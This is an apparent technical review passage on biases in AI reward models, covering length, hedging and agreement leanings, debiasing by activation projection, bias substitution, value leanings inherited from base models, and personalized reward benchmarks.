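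The correlations were weak, with an average size of 0.08 to 0.12 depending on the reward model, but they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. That higher range corresponds to 4 to 16 percent of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers.

This is the weakest evidence of the four because the test doesn't control for answer quality. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers more typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The OpenAssistant model is older than Qwen2.5, so it can't have learned Qwen2.5's phrasing from its training data. Perhaps answers that resemble Qwen2.5's are better, or share some feature, such as formatting, that reward models score highly. A controlled test would need to compare the same content in the phrasing of different language models.

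### Projecting a direction out

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the leanings without retraining the reward models. Before a reward model produces a score, its last layer represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. In a standard reward model, the score is a weighted sum of these numbers. The method has four steps:

1. Feed the reward model pairs of answers that differ in the feature, such as verbose and concise solutions to the same problem, and record the activations at the last token.
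2. Subtract the average activations of the concise answers from those of the verbose ones, and rescale the difference to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity.
3. For a new answer with activations $h$, calculate how far $h$ extends along that direction, $p \cdot h$, and subtract that part: $h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$. With $\alpha = 1$ this removes the component completely.
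4. Calculate the score from $h_{\text{new}}$.

In an invented example with two activations, the average for verbose answers minus the average for concise answers is (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives $p$ = (0.6, 0.8). A new answer has activations (2, 1), so $p \cdot h$ = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations leaves (0.8, −0.6). If the score weights are 1 and 0.5, the score falls from 2.5 to 0.5.

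Whether this is safe depends on what else lies along $p$. Suppose that being correct adds (1, 0) to an answer's activations, which raises its score by 1 point. The projection leaves only (0.64, −0.48), which raises the score by 0.4 points. The reward model now gives 60 percent less credit for correctness, because correctness and verbosity overlap in the activations. If the two directions were at right angles, the credit for correctness would not change.

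The overlap between length and correctness seems to be small. The Allen Institute's model now ranked the correct verbose solution first 75.5 percent of the time, up from 56.2 percent, and its accuracy with the original lengths barely changed. The Skywork Llama model improved only from 67.7 to 69.8 percent. The OpenAssistant model fell from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, which is the right result for a model that can't recognize correct solutions.

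The method also shrank the average hedging penalty to less than four points in every model. The remaining preference depended more on whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. On MMLU, the Skywork Llama model now preferred the plain version of a correct answer on 65 percent of the questions it ranked correctly and 34 percent of those it got wrong. The activations apparently contained some information about whether the reward model was right, which the hedging penalty had obscured.

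Removing a direction completely can also make a reward model worse. In another test, the researchers added the label "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how well the label each reward model preferred correlated with the model's accuracy. For Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Skywork Llama model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing them at half strength left it unchanged. A developer would have to tune $\alpha$ for each reward model.

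Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent with the length correction, and was also 69.3 percent with the length, position and hedging corrections combined. Fein and colleagues accept losses of less than five points. This standard is lenient, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, but the actual losses were small. The Allen Institute's model lost 1.9 points with the length correction.

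The test closest to practical use was best-of-N sampling. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 open-ended prompts. The mean absolute correlation between reward and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The researchers estimated a new direction for this test from the longest and shortest answers to other prompts. Those answers could differ in quality as well as length, so this direction isolates length less well than the one from the math problems. On math, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of selected solutions that were correct rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Nearly all of that gain came from the OpenAssistant model.

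An existing method that fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it did worse here. It cut the correlation across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The within-prompt correlation is the one that affects users, because best-of-N sampling only compares answers to the same prompt.

### Why the method fails for agreement

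A useful correction would remove a reward model's leaning toward agreement only when the user is wrong, but the models' activations barely distinguish agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones. Fein and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart, and it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same kind of classifier scored between 0.84 and 1.00 at telling verbose from concise answers.

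Projecting out the agreement direction therefore removes both kinds. On the BigBench question set, the Allen Institute's model followed wrong suggestions 52 percent of the time after the projection, only slightly less than the 55 percent before. Right suggestions corrected the model's own mistakes in only 20 percent of cases, down from 78. On math, the model followed wrong suggestions more often, at 89 percent instead of 76. This is the same problem as the overlap with correctness in the invented example. To penalize only bad agreement, a reward model has to distinguish users who are right from users who are wrong, and that depends on facts rather than style.

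### Removing one leaning can bring out another

Even a correction that works on the reward model can have side effects in the language model trained with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the first paper, explains that this happens because features of answers tend to occur together. If a language model's shorter answers also tend to sound more confident, training it to be brief will also make it sound more confident.

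In the simplest version of their model, the features follow a normal distribution. Suppose length and confidence each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 in the language model's answers, and $\beta = 1$. Subtracting one point of reward per standard deviation of length shortens the average answer by 1 standard deviation and raises average confidence by 0.5. The reward model's own leaning towards confidence does not change. The answers become more confident because the length reward no longer pushes confidence down.

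The correction can shift average quality in the same way. It lowers quality by 0.5 if longer answers from this language model are usually better, with a correlation of 0.5, and raises it by 0.5 if they are usually worse, with a correlation of −0.5. Lamparth and colleagues use such cases to prove that a developer cannot tell a successful correction from a harmful one using any score on a fixed set of test answers, because the reward model and the test answers are identical in all the cases and only the language model differs. To tell them apart, the developer has to compare answers from language models trained with and without the correction, and also measure features that the correction did not target.

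They tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B with the Skywork Llama reward model and subtracting a penalty for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of length. They used three penalty levels and ran each with four random seeds.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean length (tokens) | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 0.82 |
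| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 0.84 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and did not change multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer, fell by 15 points while the model's stated confidence rose. Confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the change. Agreement with users did not change significantly.

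It is less certain that the reward model's bias toward confidence was the reason. This is plausible because the same reward model penalized hedged correct answers by 27 points in the earlier test, and cutting hedges is an easy way to shorten an answer. However, confidence rose by only 0.04, and Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the reward for confidence had more influence on the answers after training. The accuracy estimate at the highest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 29 to 52 percent, and the experiment used only one reward model and one language model.

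The paper also re-examines the projection method's best-of-64 results, using comparisons that adjust for length. For four models, answers chosen by the corrected reward model beat those chosen by the original in 51 to 54 percent of cases, but for the Allen Institute's model they won only 46 percent. This model had slightly favored shorter answers to the open-ended prompts, and removing that leaning made its choices worse. The length adjustment is imperfect, so a small part of these differences may come from length.

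Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such leanings and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve showed that the trained language model improved but did not measure enough of the features that the correction might have shifted.

### Correcting several features at once

If the trouble comes from correcting one feature alone, correcting several together may help. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) corrects for five: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. The method finds neurons (single activations inside the reward model) that rise or fall with each feature, and fixes them at their median values while the model scores an answer. This is meant to estimate what the scores would be if both answers had the same amount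 of each feature. The method changes less than 2 percent of the neurons, mostly in early layers, whereas Fein and colleagues edit the last layer.

They compared this with a fixed length penalty and with the curve-fitting method on RM-Bench, a benchmark with an easy part, where the better answer also has the more attractive style, and a hard part, where the worse answer does. These are the results for FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3:

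| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Curve fitting | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixing neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Curve fitting changes the model from favoring the attractive style to disfavoring it, while its overall accuracy stays the same. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids this trade-off, but for this reward model it does so mainly by changing very little, and accuracy on the hard part is still no better than chance. With a second, smaller reward model, accuracy on the hard part rose from 45.7 to 47.6 percent.

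Llama 3 8B, trained on preferences from the corrected smaller model, won 50.1 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, up from 47.5 with the uncorrected one. Its answers were as long as before, so the improvement didn't come from brevity. With the length penalty, it won 40.2 percent. The method is causal in that it intervenes on neurons, but it chooses them by correlation, and a neuron that tracks length may also track content. The researchers also didn't measure features outside their five, such as confidence, so substitution remains possible here too.

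### One norm for every user

All these tests measure reward models against a norm that was set in advance and is the same for every user. It is hard to object to a norm against agreeing with a wrong answer to a math problem, but the right length and amount of hedging depend on the user. A doctor may want every doubt spelled out, while someone playing a quiz may find hedges annoying.

The length test covers only users who stated no preference, so it gives some evidence about a model's leaning but none about its responsiveness, as the worked example uses those terms.

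The projection removes the verbosity direction for every user, but a reward model may need that direction to detect whether an answer is as long as the user asked for. If so, the projection would remove the leaning but also leave requests for detail with little effect on the score. The math problems cannot test this because none of them contains such a request. Scoring the existing solutions twice more, once with each problem asking for every step and once with it asking for a brief solution, would show whether such requests still affect the score after the projection.

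## Value leanings inherited from the base model

In the math tests in the previous section, a correct solution should score higher than a wrong one, but questions about values rarely have such a standard. Nobody can mark "freedom" or "love" as the wrong answer to what matters most, so researchers have compared reward models with one another or with survey respondents. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models and traced part of the difference between them to the language models they started from.

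Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, called the base model, and training it further on preference pairs until it produces useful scores. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are common choices. The base model has already learned from far more text than the preference data contain, so some of its tendencies may remain in the reward model.

### Scoring every word as an answer

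A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 128,000 in Llama 3 and 256,000 in Gemma 2. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, a search that is certain to find its highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. One Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "freedom" highest. The question gives no criteria for choosing between these words, so the scores reflect how each model fills that gap.

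To measure that difference, the 2026 study used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two categories. *Agency* covers the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and *communion* covers relationships with others (love, family, friendship). The researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computation, they scored only nouns from the dictionary here, not the whole vocabulary. Six of the ten reward models were based on Llama and four on Gemma.

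Raw scores could not be compared directly between reward models. On the original question, the average score over all tokens was about −30 for one model and +17 for another. The researchers therefore converted scores to ranks and took the median rank of each category for each model and prompt.

When the prompt was a request for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The differences were moderate, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, which means that the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The groups overlapped a lot. If the ranks are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen result from the group with the higher average is higher than one from the other group about 61 percent of the time.

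The questions about the worst thing help check whether a model's rankings depend on what words mean, much like the opposite requests in the crossed design. A model that simply favors the word "family" would rank it high as both the best and the worst thing. For agency and communion, the differences between the groups reversed when the question changed from best to worst, so they seem to reflect the words' meanings.

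Results from a second dictionary, which covers five moral categories, mostly failed the same check. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher as answers, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a bias toward certain words more than a moral leaning.

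These results are probably less certain than the statistical tests imply. With ten reward models, there are only 210 ways to choose which four are labeled Gemma, so shuffling the labels among the models could not give a p-value below about 0.005. The study reports p-values below 0.001 for the moral categories, so its tests must count different prompts as separate evidence, although many of the 54 prompts are close paraphrases. Size is also confounded with base model, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

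### The same difference in the base models' own word probabilities

If the reward models inherited these differences, the base models should show them too. The researchers compared the probabilities that the smallest Gemma 2 model and a similar-sized Llama 3.2 model gave to 82 dictionary nouns as the next word after the question. Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did, Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for negative questions. These results held for both the instruction-tuned versions and the original versions, which had only learned to predict text, so the difference existed before either company trained its model to follow instructions.

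They also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The formula for a language model after reinforcement learning, given near the beginning, can be solved for the reward. With $\beta = 1$ it gives

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + \text{constant}$$

The log ratio alone can give a high reward to text that both models would almost never write. For example, a meaningless word fragment with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama gets a reward of log 1,000, or 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the fragment's score to almost nothing. A word with a probability of 0.1 under Gemma and 0.5 under Llama gets 0.3 × log 5, or 0.48.

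To test this measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", and the measure ranked all ten highest. In the comparison of Llama with Gemma, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens (0.50), and "Love" scored second lowest (−0.39), just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

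This result depends heavily on two words and one question. The words Llama favored included "friend", a communion word, with a score of 0.06. The test with 82 nouns is better evidence for a difference between whole categories.

The leaning can also enter twice when a developer trains a Llama model with a Llama-based reward model, because the two models share an origin. Suppose the language model is already three times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love", and the reward model scores "freedom" half a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, raising them from 3 to about 4.9. The penalty for moving away from the original model does not help, because that model has the same leaning.

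### Training with identical data

The ten public reward models differ in more than their base model, so the researchers also trained their own. They started from the same two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and kept the preference data and all training settings identical. They saved each reward model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary again.

In the run with 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The ranks then stabilized before the gap closed. As expected, the Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy".

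The Bradley-Terry loss probably explains why the gap remained. Training changes scores only as far as this lowers the loss on the preference pairs. If few pairs contrast an answer about personal success with one about relationships, a reward model can predict nearly all the pairs correctly and still rank those two kinds of answers as it did at the start.

More data helped narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. The researchers trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, and they conclude that it takes about 100,000 or more to largely remove the gap. This is hard to reconcile with the Skywork run. Each step used 16 pairs, so the first four checkpoints covered about 64,000 pairs, and the remaining new pairs in that dataset did little to close the gap. The researchers found that the source of the data made little difference overall. The 100,000 threshold is at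 best a rough guide because it comes from very few runs and a single question.

It also doesn't hold for other base models. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 3B favored communion even more than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during the Skywork run, may have widened slightly, and was still clear after 106,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

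The experiments used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by keeping the base model's original parameters fixed and training a small set of added ones. Training all the parameters might remove more of the leaning, but the study didn't test this.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models during reinforcement learning. Values shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model had more lasting effects than the feedback dataset or the training method.

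### The base model as a facet, and the missing neutral point

In educational testing terms, the reward models are raters, the words are the work they rate, and the base model is a facet that groups the raters, as a training school might group examiners. The finding is an interaction between base model and value category, which resembles differential rater functioning except that a whole family of raters shares it. It does not reflect differences in overall severity, because ranking the words removes those differences.

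An interaction shows how the groups differ from each other, but it has no zero point of its own. Take these invented percentile ranks, where higher means more preferred:

| Base model | Agency words | Communion words | Communion minus agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| Gemma | 50 | 80 | +30 |
| Qwen | 30 | 90 | +60 |

With only Llama and Gemma in the analysis, the average gap is 20. Llama's gap is 10 points below average, so it appears to lean towards agency, and Gemma's is 10 points above, so it appears to lean towards communion. Adding Qwen raises the average to 33, which puts Gemma 3 points below it. Gemma then appears to lean slightly towards agency, although its scores have not changed.

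All three models in the table prefer communion words, and the real models show a similar preference. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. A "preference for agency" in Llama therefore means a weaker preference for communion than Gemma has, at least at the top of the ranking.

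The comparison proves that at least one of the models has a leaning, because two reward models trained on identical preferences can't both match the people who supplied them if they rank the same answers differently. If those people's own gap were 10, the Llama-based model would be right and the Gemma-based one would have the leaning. If it were 30, the reverse would be true, and at 50 both models would undervalue communion. Deciding between these cases requires a human anchor, as in the worked example.

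The 2025 study made a rough comparison between reward models and human preferences using EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things, people or concepts and pick the one they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices on more than 7,000 items and had the ten reward models score the same items. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.29 between a model and the website's visitors, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, this means that a model and the visitors put about 64 percent of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78 percent.

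The models share some departures from the human visitors' ranking. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models placed it 320th on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it around 6,591st. The researchers suggest that this gap comes from safety training, because mentions of identity groups are common in the harmful answers that annotators reject. If so, preference data can add a leaning as well as reduce one.

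The visitors' rankings are a weak basis for comparison, however. The visitors chose to take part and saw pictures. Some items also had very few comparisons, which lowers the correlation with any model. The visitors also answered a different question, since someone may rank "Universe" above "love" without thinking it a better answer to the question of what the greatest thing is.

The 2025 study also shows that the effect of the base model is easily confused with other differences. On its own, the base model accounted for 27 percent of the variation in how similar two reward models' rankings were. Most of this disappeared once the analysis included the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. Three of the four Gemma-based models were among the top five, so leaderboard position is partly a proxy for the base model. The controlled training runs are better evidence because they don't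 have this problem.

### Reward models compared with survey respondents

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used people as the reference from the start. Elle, who also co-wrote the 2026 word study, tested seven open reward models: Beaver, LLM-Blender, Starling, Ultra and three from OpenAssistant. All seven date from about 2023, and Elle ran most of the tests in 2024, so the results may not apply to current reward models.

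The main test used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, answered by 60 demographic groups in the United States. A reward model scored every answer option. Elle turned the scores into percentages with the softmax function, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. Elle then compared these percentages with the share of respondents who chose each option.

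Suppose the scores for "good", "neither" and "bad" are 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 67, 24 and 9 percent. Suppose also that 50, 30 and 20 percent of respondents chose these options. The distance between the two distributions is the amount that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The distance here is 0.275, out of a maximum of 2. Elle's alignment score is 1 minus the ratio of the distance to the maximum, or 0.86.

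On a second dataset, PRISM, drawn from people's conversations with language models, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 for Beaver to 0.93 for the larger of two OpenAssistant models based on Pythia. Elle concludes that alignment depends mostly on the reward model. Part of the difference between models may come only from the scale of their scores. If the scores in the example were 4, 2 and 0, the model would put the options in the same order, but its alignment would fall from 0.86 to 0.72. A reward model with a wide range of scores appears to have stronger preferences than one with a narrow range, and usually appears less aligned.

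The reward models largely matched the same groups best. Across all the groups in the Pew surveys, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but only 0.42 for education and 0.30 for ethnicity. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and matched people with strong political ideologies and members of some religious groups less well. On PRISM the correlations were weaker, ranging from 0.08 to 0.66 depending on the attribute.

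The reward models may match moderates better than they match people with strong ideologies because the models' opinions are weak, rather than because they share a leaning. A reward model with no opinions would give three options a third each. Its alignment would be 0.95 with a group that splits 40, 30 and 30 percent, and 0.65 with a group that splits 80, 10 and 10. If people with strong ideologies answer more one-sidedly than moderates, any reward model with weak opinions will match them less well, whatever its values are. Subtracting each group's alignment with a model that has no opinions would show how much of the pattern remains.

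Elle also tested for stereotypes, using questions where a reward model could choose a stereotyped answer, its opposite, or "unknown". Here the results differed widely between models. Beaver never preferred "unknown", even when the question gave no basis for an answer, while the smaller Pythia model usually preferred it. On another dataset, Ultra and LLM-Blender preferred stereotyped sentences, while several other models showed no clear preference.

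### Telling the model which group to represent

A reward model with a leaning could still serve different users well if it responded to information about them. To test this, Elle put a short text before each survey question in one of three forms: a self-description ("I was born as a female"), an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question about the attribute with its answer filled in. The texts covered 12 attributes, including age, income, religion and political party. Elle checked whether the reward model's scores matched the described group's answers better with the text than without it.

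Adding text to steer the models toward target groups mostly didn't work. The effect sizes were small by the usual conventions: 0.086 for the self-description, 0.148 for the instruction and 0.064 for the question with its answer. They were statistically significant, as even small effects can be with thousands of comparisons. Most models matched the target groups better without the added text, so a larger effect doesn't mean the steering worked better. The added text also made two models more likely to reward stereotyped sentences and one model less likely.

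These results suggest low responsiveness, but the test was hard because the reward models were given group labels rather than stated preferences. Knowing that someone is a woman or earns less than $30,000 reveals little about their view of automation, for example. When two groups give almost the same answers, even a perfectly responsive reward model should barely change its scores. The next section describes a fairer test, using newer reward models that receive detailed profiles or explicit criteria.

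### From single words and survey items to conversations

Users rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word or to answer a Pew survey. An ordinary answer has hundreds of words, and its score depends on accuracy, completeness and style as well as values. A moderate difference in the ranking of single words could therefore have no noticeable effect on that score.

Christian and colleagues offer two replies to the concern that their results may not hold for longer answers. First, the results held across 54 versions of the question, up from the original few. This rules out an accident of wording, but the answers were still short. Second, the 2025 study searched for longer answers by starting with a filler string and repeatedly swapping tokens to raise or lower the score. The best strings contained similar words to the best single tokens. But the study describes this search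 for only one reward model, based on Gemma, so it can't show that Llama-based and Gemma-based models still differ on longer answers. Many of the strings were also ungrammatical mixtures that no language model would normally write. In the same study, Christian and colleagues say they are uncertain how far the findings apply to reward models in actual use.

The 2026 paper argues that the highest-scoring words matter most because training pushes a language model towards them. That follows from the formula, but the researchers didn't train a language model to confirm it.

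Elle defends multiple-choice questions on different grounds. Tests of a language model's opinions often fail because the model refuses to answer or gives an invalid answer, whereas a reward model scores every option. Elle also varied the format of one survey question and found no significant change in how the models ranked the options. This supports the method's reliability but doesn't address whether the same opinions affect scores on ordinary answers.

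Malik and colleagues provide the best evidence on full-length answers. They had reward models based on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a descendant of Llama from the Allen Institute) rank eight language models' answers to 977 chat prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. Differences in answer quality can't explain this, because every reward model scored the same answers. The effect also held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data.

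So the base model does affect scores on realistic answers. However, that study measured a preference for a model family's own writing, which could come from phrasing or formatting rather than values. A direct test would have reward models with different base models score two complete answers to an everyday question, such as whether to move to another city for a job. One answer would emphasize career and the other family, and the models would score both for users who had said which mattered more to them.

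Switching to another base model to avoid an unwanted value leaning can make a reward model less useful for reinforcement learning. When Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Tulu model, reward models that had started from a different model often failed to improve it, even if they scored well on the benchmark. Best-of-N sampling did not have this problem, so developers who use it have more freedom to choose a base model for its values.

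## Reward models that are told what the user wants

The demographic labels that Elle tried did little to steer reward models. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models much more information about each user, with about 200 statements of the user's values and four descriptions of the user's preferred style. They also tested the same answers for users with opposite preferences, so their data come close to the crossed design in the worked example.

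### Profiles from a survey, answers from GPT-4o

The value profiles come from the World Values Survey, which covers topics such as religion, family and politics in dozens of countries. Researchers often summarize its results on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put quality of life first. Ghate and colleagues chose 18 respondents with different mixes of answers and turned those answers into plain sentences, such as "God is not important in my life". They then paired each respondent with all 16 combinations of four style preferences, making 288 user profiles. The style preferences were long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold.

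The answers respond to 24 questions that people had asked chatbots, such as "Should I believe in God?". GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, taking opposite sides on a related survey item, and then rewrote both in contrasting styles. The long versions averaged 218 words and the short ones 49. Three annotators checked 200 of the answers and found nearly all acceptable.

For each question and style feature, a model had to pick one reply from each of six pairs. In four pairs, the replies took opposite sides, and the correct one matched the user's values. In the other two, the replies took the same side in different styles, and the correct one used the style the user preferred.

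Ghate and colleagues tested two trained reward models from Skywork and four LLM judges: GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Newer models may well do better.

### Preferences without a profile

Without any information about the user, all six models tended to favor replies that gave God little importance, put quality of life above security, showed little national pride and called for less respect for authority. The models differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. In style, most favored long, formal and difficult text. GPT-4.1 mini also favored confident replies, while Gemini preferred short ones.

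In the math test by Fein and colleagues, Skywork reward models built on the same two base models penalized long solutions, but here they preferred long replies to questions of opinion. A developer who measures a length bias on one kind of question therefore can't assume it runs in the same direction on another.

### How far the profile moved them

These are the accuracies for the two trained reward models and the two stronger judges, averaged over four groups of users and rounded:

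| Model | No profile | Values only | Style only | Both | Both, values first | Both, style first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 46% | 50% | 58% | 57% | 56% | 59% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 45% | 53% | 60% | 63% | 62% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44% | 62% | 61% | 67% | 67% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 65% | 62% | 71% | 71% | 68% |

The scores in the two middle columns are better than they look, because each kind of information helps with only some of the pairs. A perfect reward model given only the user's style would get both style pairs right but would be at chance on values, so it would average 67 percent. Given only the user's values, it would average 83 percent.

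Half of the users want each style, so a model that isn't told the user's style is right on exactly half of the style pairs, whatever its own leaning. Its overall average therefore gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on the value pairs. By this estimate, the Skywork model based on Llama matched the user's values about 44 percent of the time without a profile and 50 percent when told the values. The one based on Qwen went from 43 to 54 percent, GPT-4.1 mini from 41 to 68, and Gemini from 45 to 73.

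By the same arithmetic, when given only the user's style, the two Skywork models must have chosen correctly in at least about 80 percent of the style pairs, and the two judges in at least about 90 percent. The trained reward models therefore respond well to a direct description of style but hardly at all to a long list of values.

These estimates rely on the scoring rules that Ghate and colleagues describe. Models with a strong secular leaning should match secular users much more often than traditional ones when given no user profile, but the Skywork model based on Qwen was about 45 percent accurate for all four groups. This may be because the groups are too coarse. In one of the paper's examples, a user in a secular group says that God is unimportant but also wants children to learn religious faith.

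Written reasoning helped some judges. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile included values. When the prompt also put values first, it produced the best result in the study, about 75 percent. On the question about God, GPT-4.1 mini had picked a reply affirming faith for a user who considered God unimportant. With reasoning, it found the relevant statement and picked the other reply. Gemini didn't improve, possibly because the researchers turned off its thinking mode and limited its output length.

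Telling the Skywork models whether to put values or style first changed their accuracy by less than two points. But the last column is hard to interpret because it isn't clear whether Ghate and colleagues still count the value-matching reply as correct when the user puts style first. If they do, a model loses points for following the instruction.

### When style and values point to different replies

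In some pairs, one reply matches the user's values but not their preferred style, while the other matches the style but not the values. When the prompt did not say which mattered more, the six models chose the reply with the right style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The difference was 47 points for the Skywork model based on Qwen.

The 33 points come from the models responding more to style than to values. This doesn't override the user's values, because the user asked for both and didn't rank them, so the models had to fill a gap. A fixed taste for long replies would cancel out. A model with that taste would pick the reply with the matching style for users who want long replies and the reply with the matching values for users who want short ones, for an even split overall.

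One possible reason the models favor style is that the profile has only four statements about style, while the relevant value is hard to find among 200 statements. Ghate and colleagues tested this by reducing the value statements to four, at least one of them relevant, and the models still favored style.

The replies may explain part of the difference. The researchers asked GPT-4o to make the styles contrast as much as possible, but replies on opposite sides of an issue were sometimes similar. For example, both replies about God call belief a personal matter. A person with the same two preferences might also notice the style first, and the study includes no human choices for comparison.

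A LessWrong post, *do llms learn our preferences or just our behaviors*, describes a related experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues. Nine language models learned from examples in which kind options were always written formally and fair options casually. When the researchers swapped the styles, the models followed the value only 30 percent of the time. They could still act on a value, and chose correctly, when the prompt said which option stood for which value.

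### The 25-point gap

Ghate and colleagues compare the best result, 75 percent accuracy, with an *oracle* condition in which the model receives only the statements that matter for the pair. Accuracy in that condition is above 99 percent. They conclude that reward models have trouble picking out the relevant parts of a profile.

Having to find the relevant statements probably does explain part of the gap, but there are other causes. The researchers used the oracle condition to filter the data, keeping only conversations where GPT-4.1 chose perfectly, so its near-perfect score is partly a result of the filtering. GPT-4.1 is also a stronger model than the six they tested. And when the prompt doesn't say whether style or values take priority, a model that understands the whole profile but puts style first would score only 83 percent, because the scoring uses values to break the tie. Giving each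 of the six models only the relevant statements would show how much of its gap comes from having to find them.

### High scores without knowing the user

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 2,830 questions, each posted by a different person. An existing dataset lists about five aspects that each person wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, each within 100 words. The prompt for the "chosen" answer listed the aspects as ones to include, and the prompt for the "rejected" answer listed them as ones to avoid.

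| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 48.5% | 59.0% | 55.8% |

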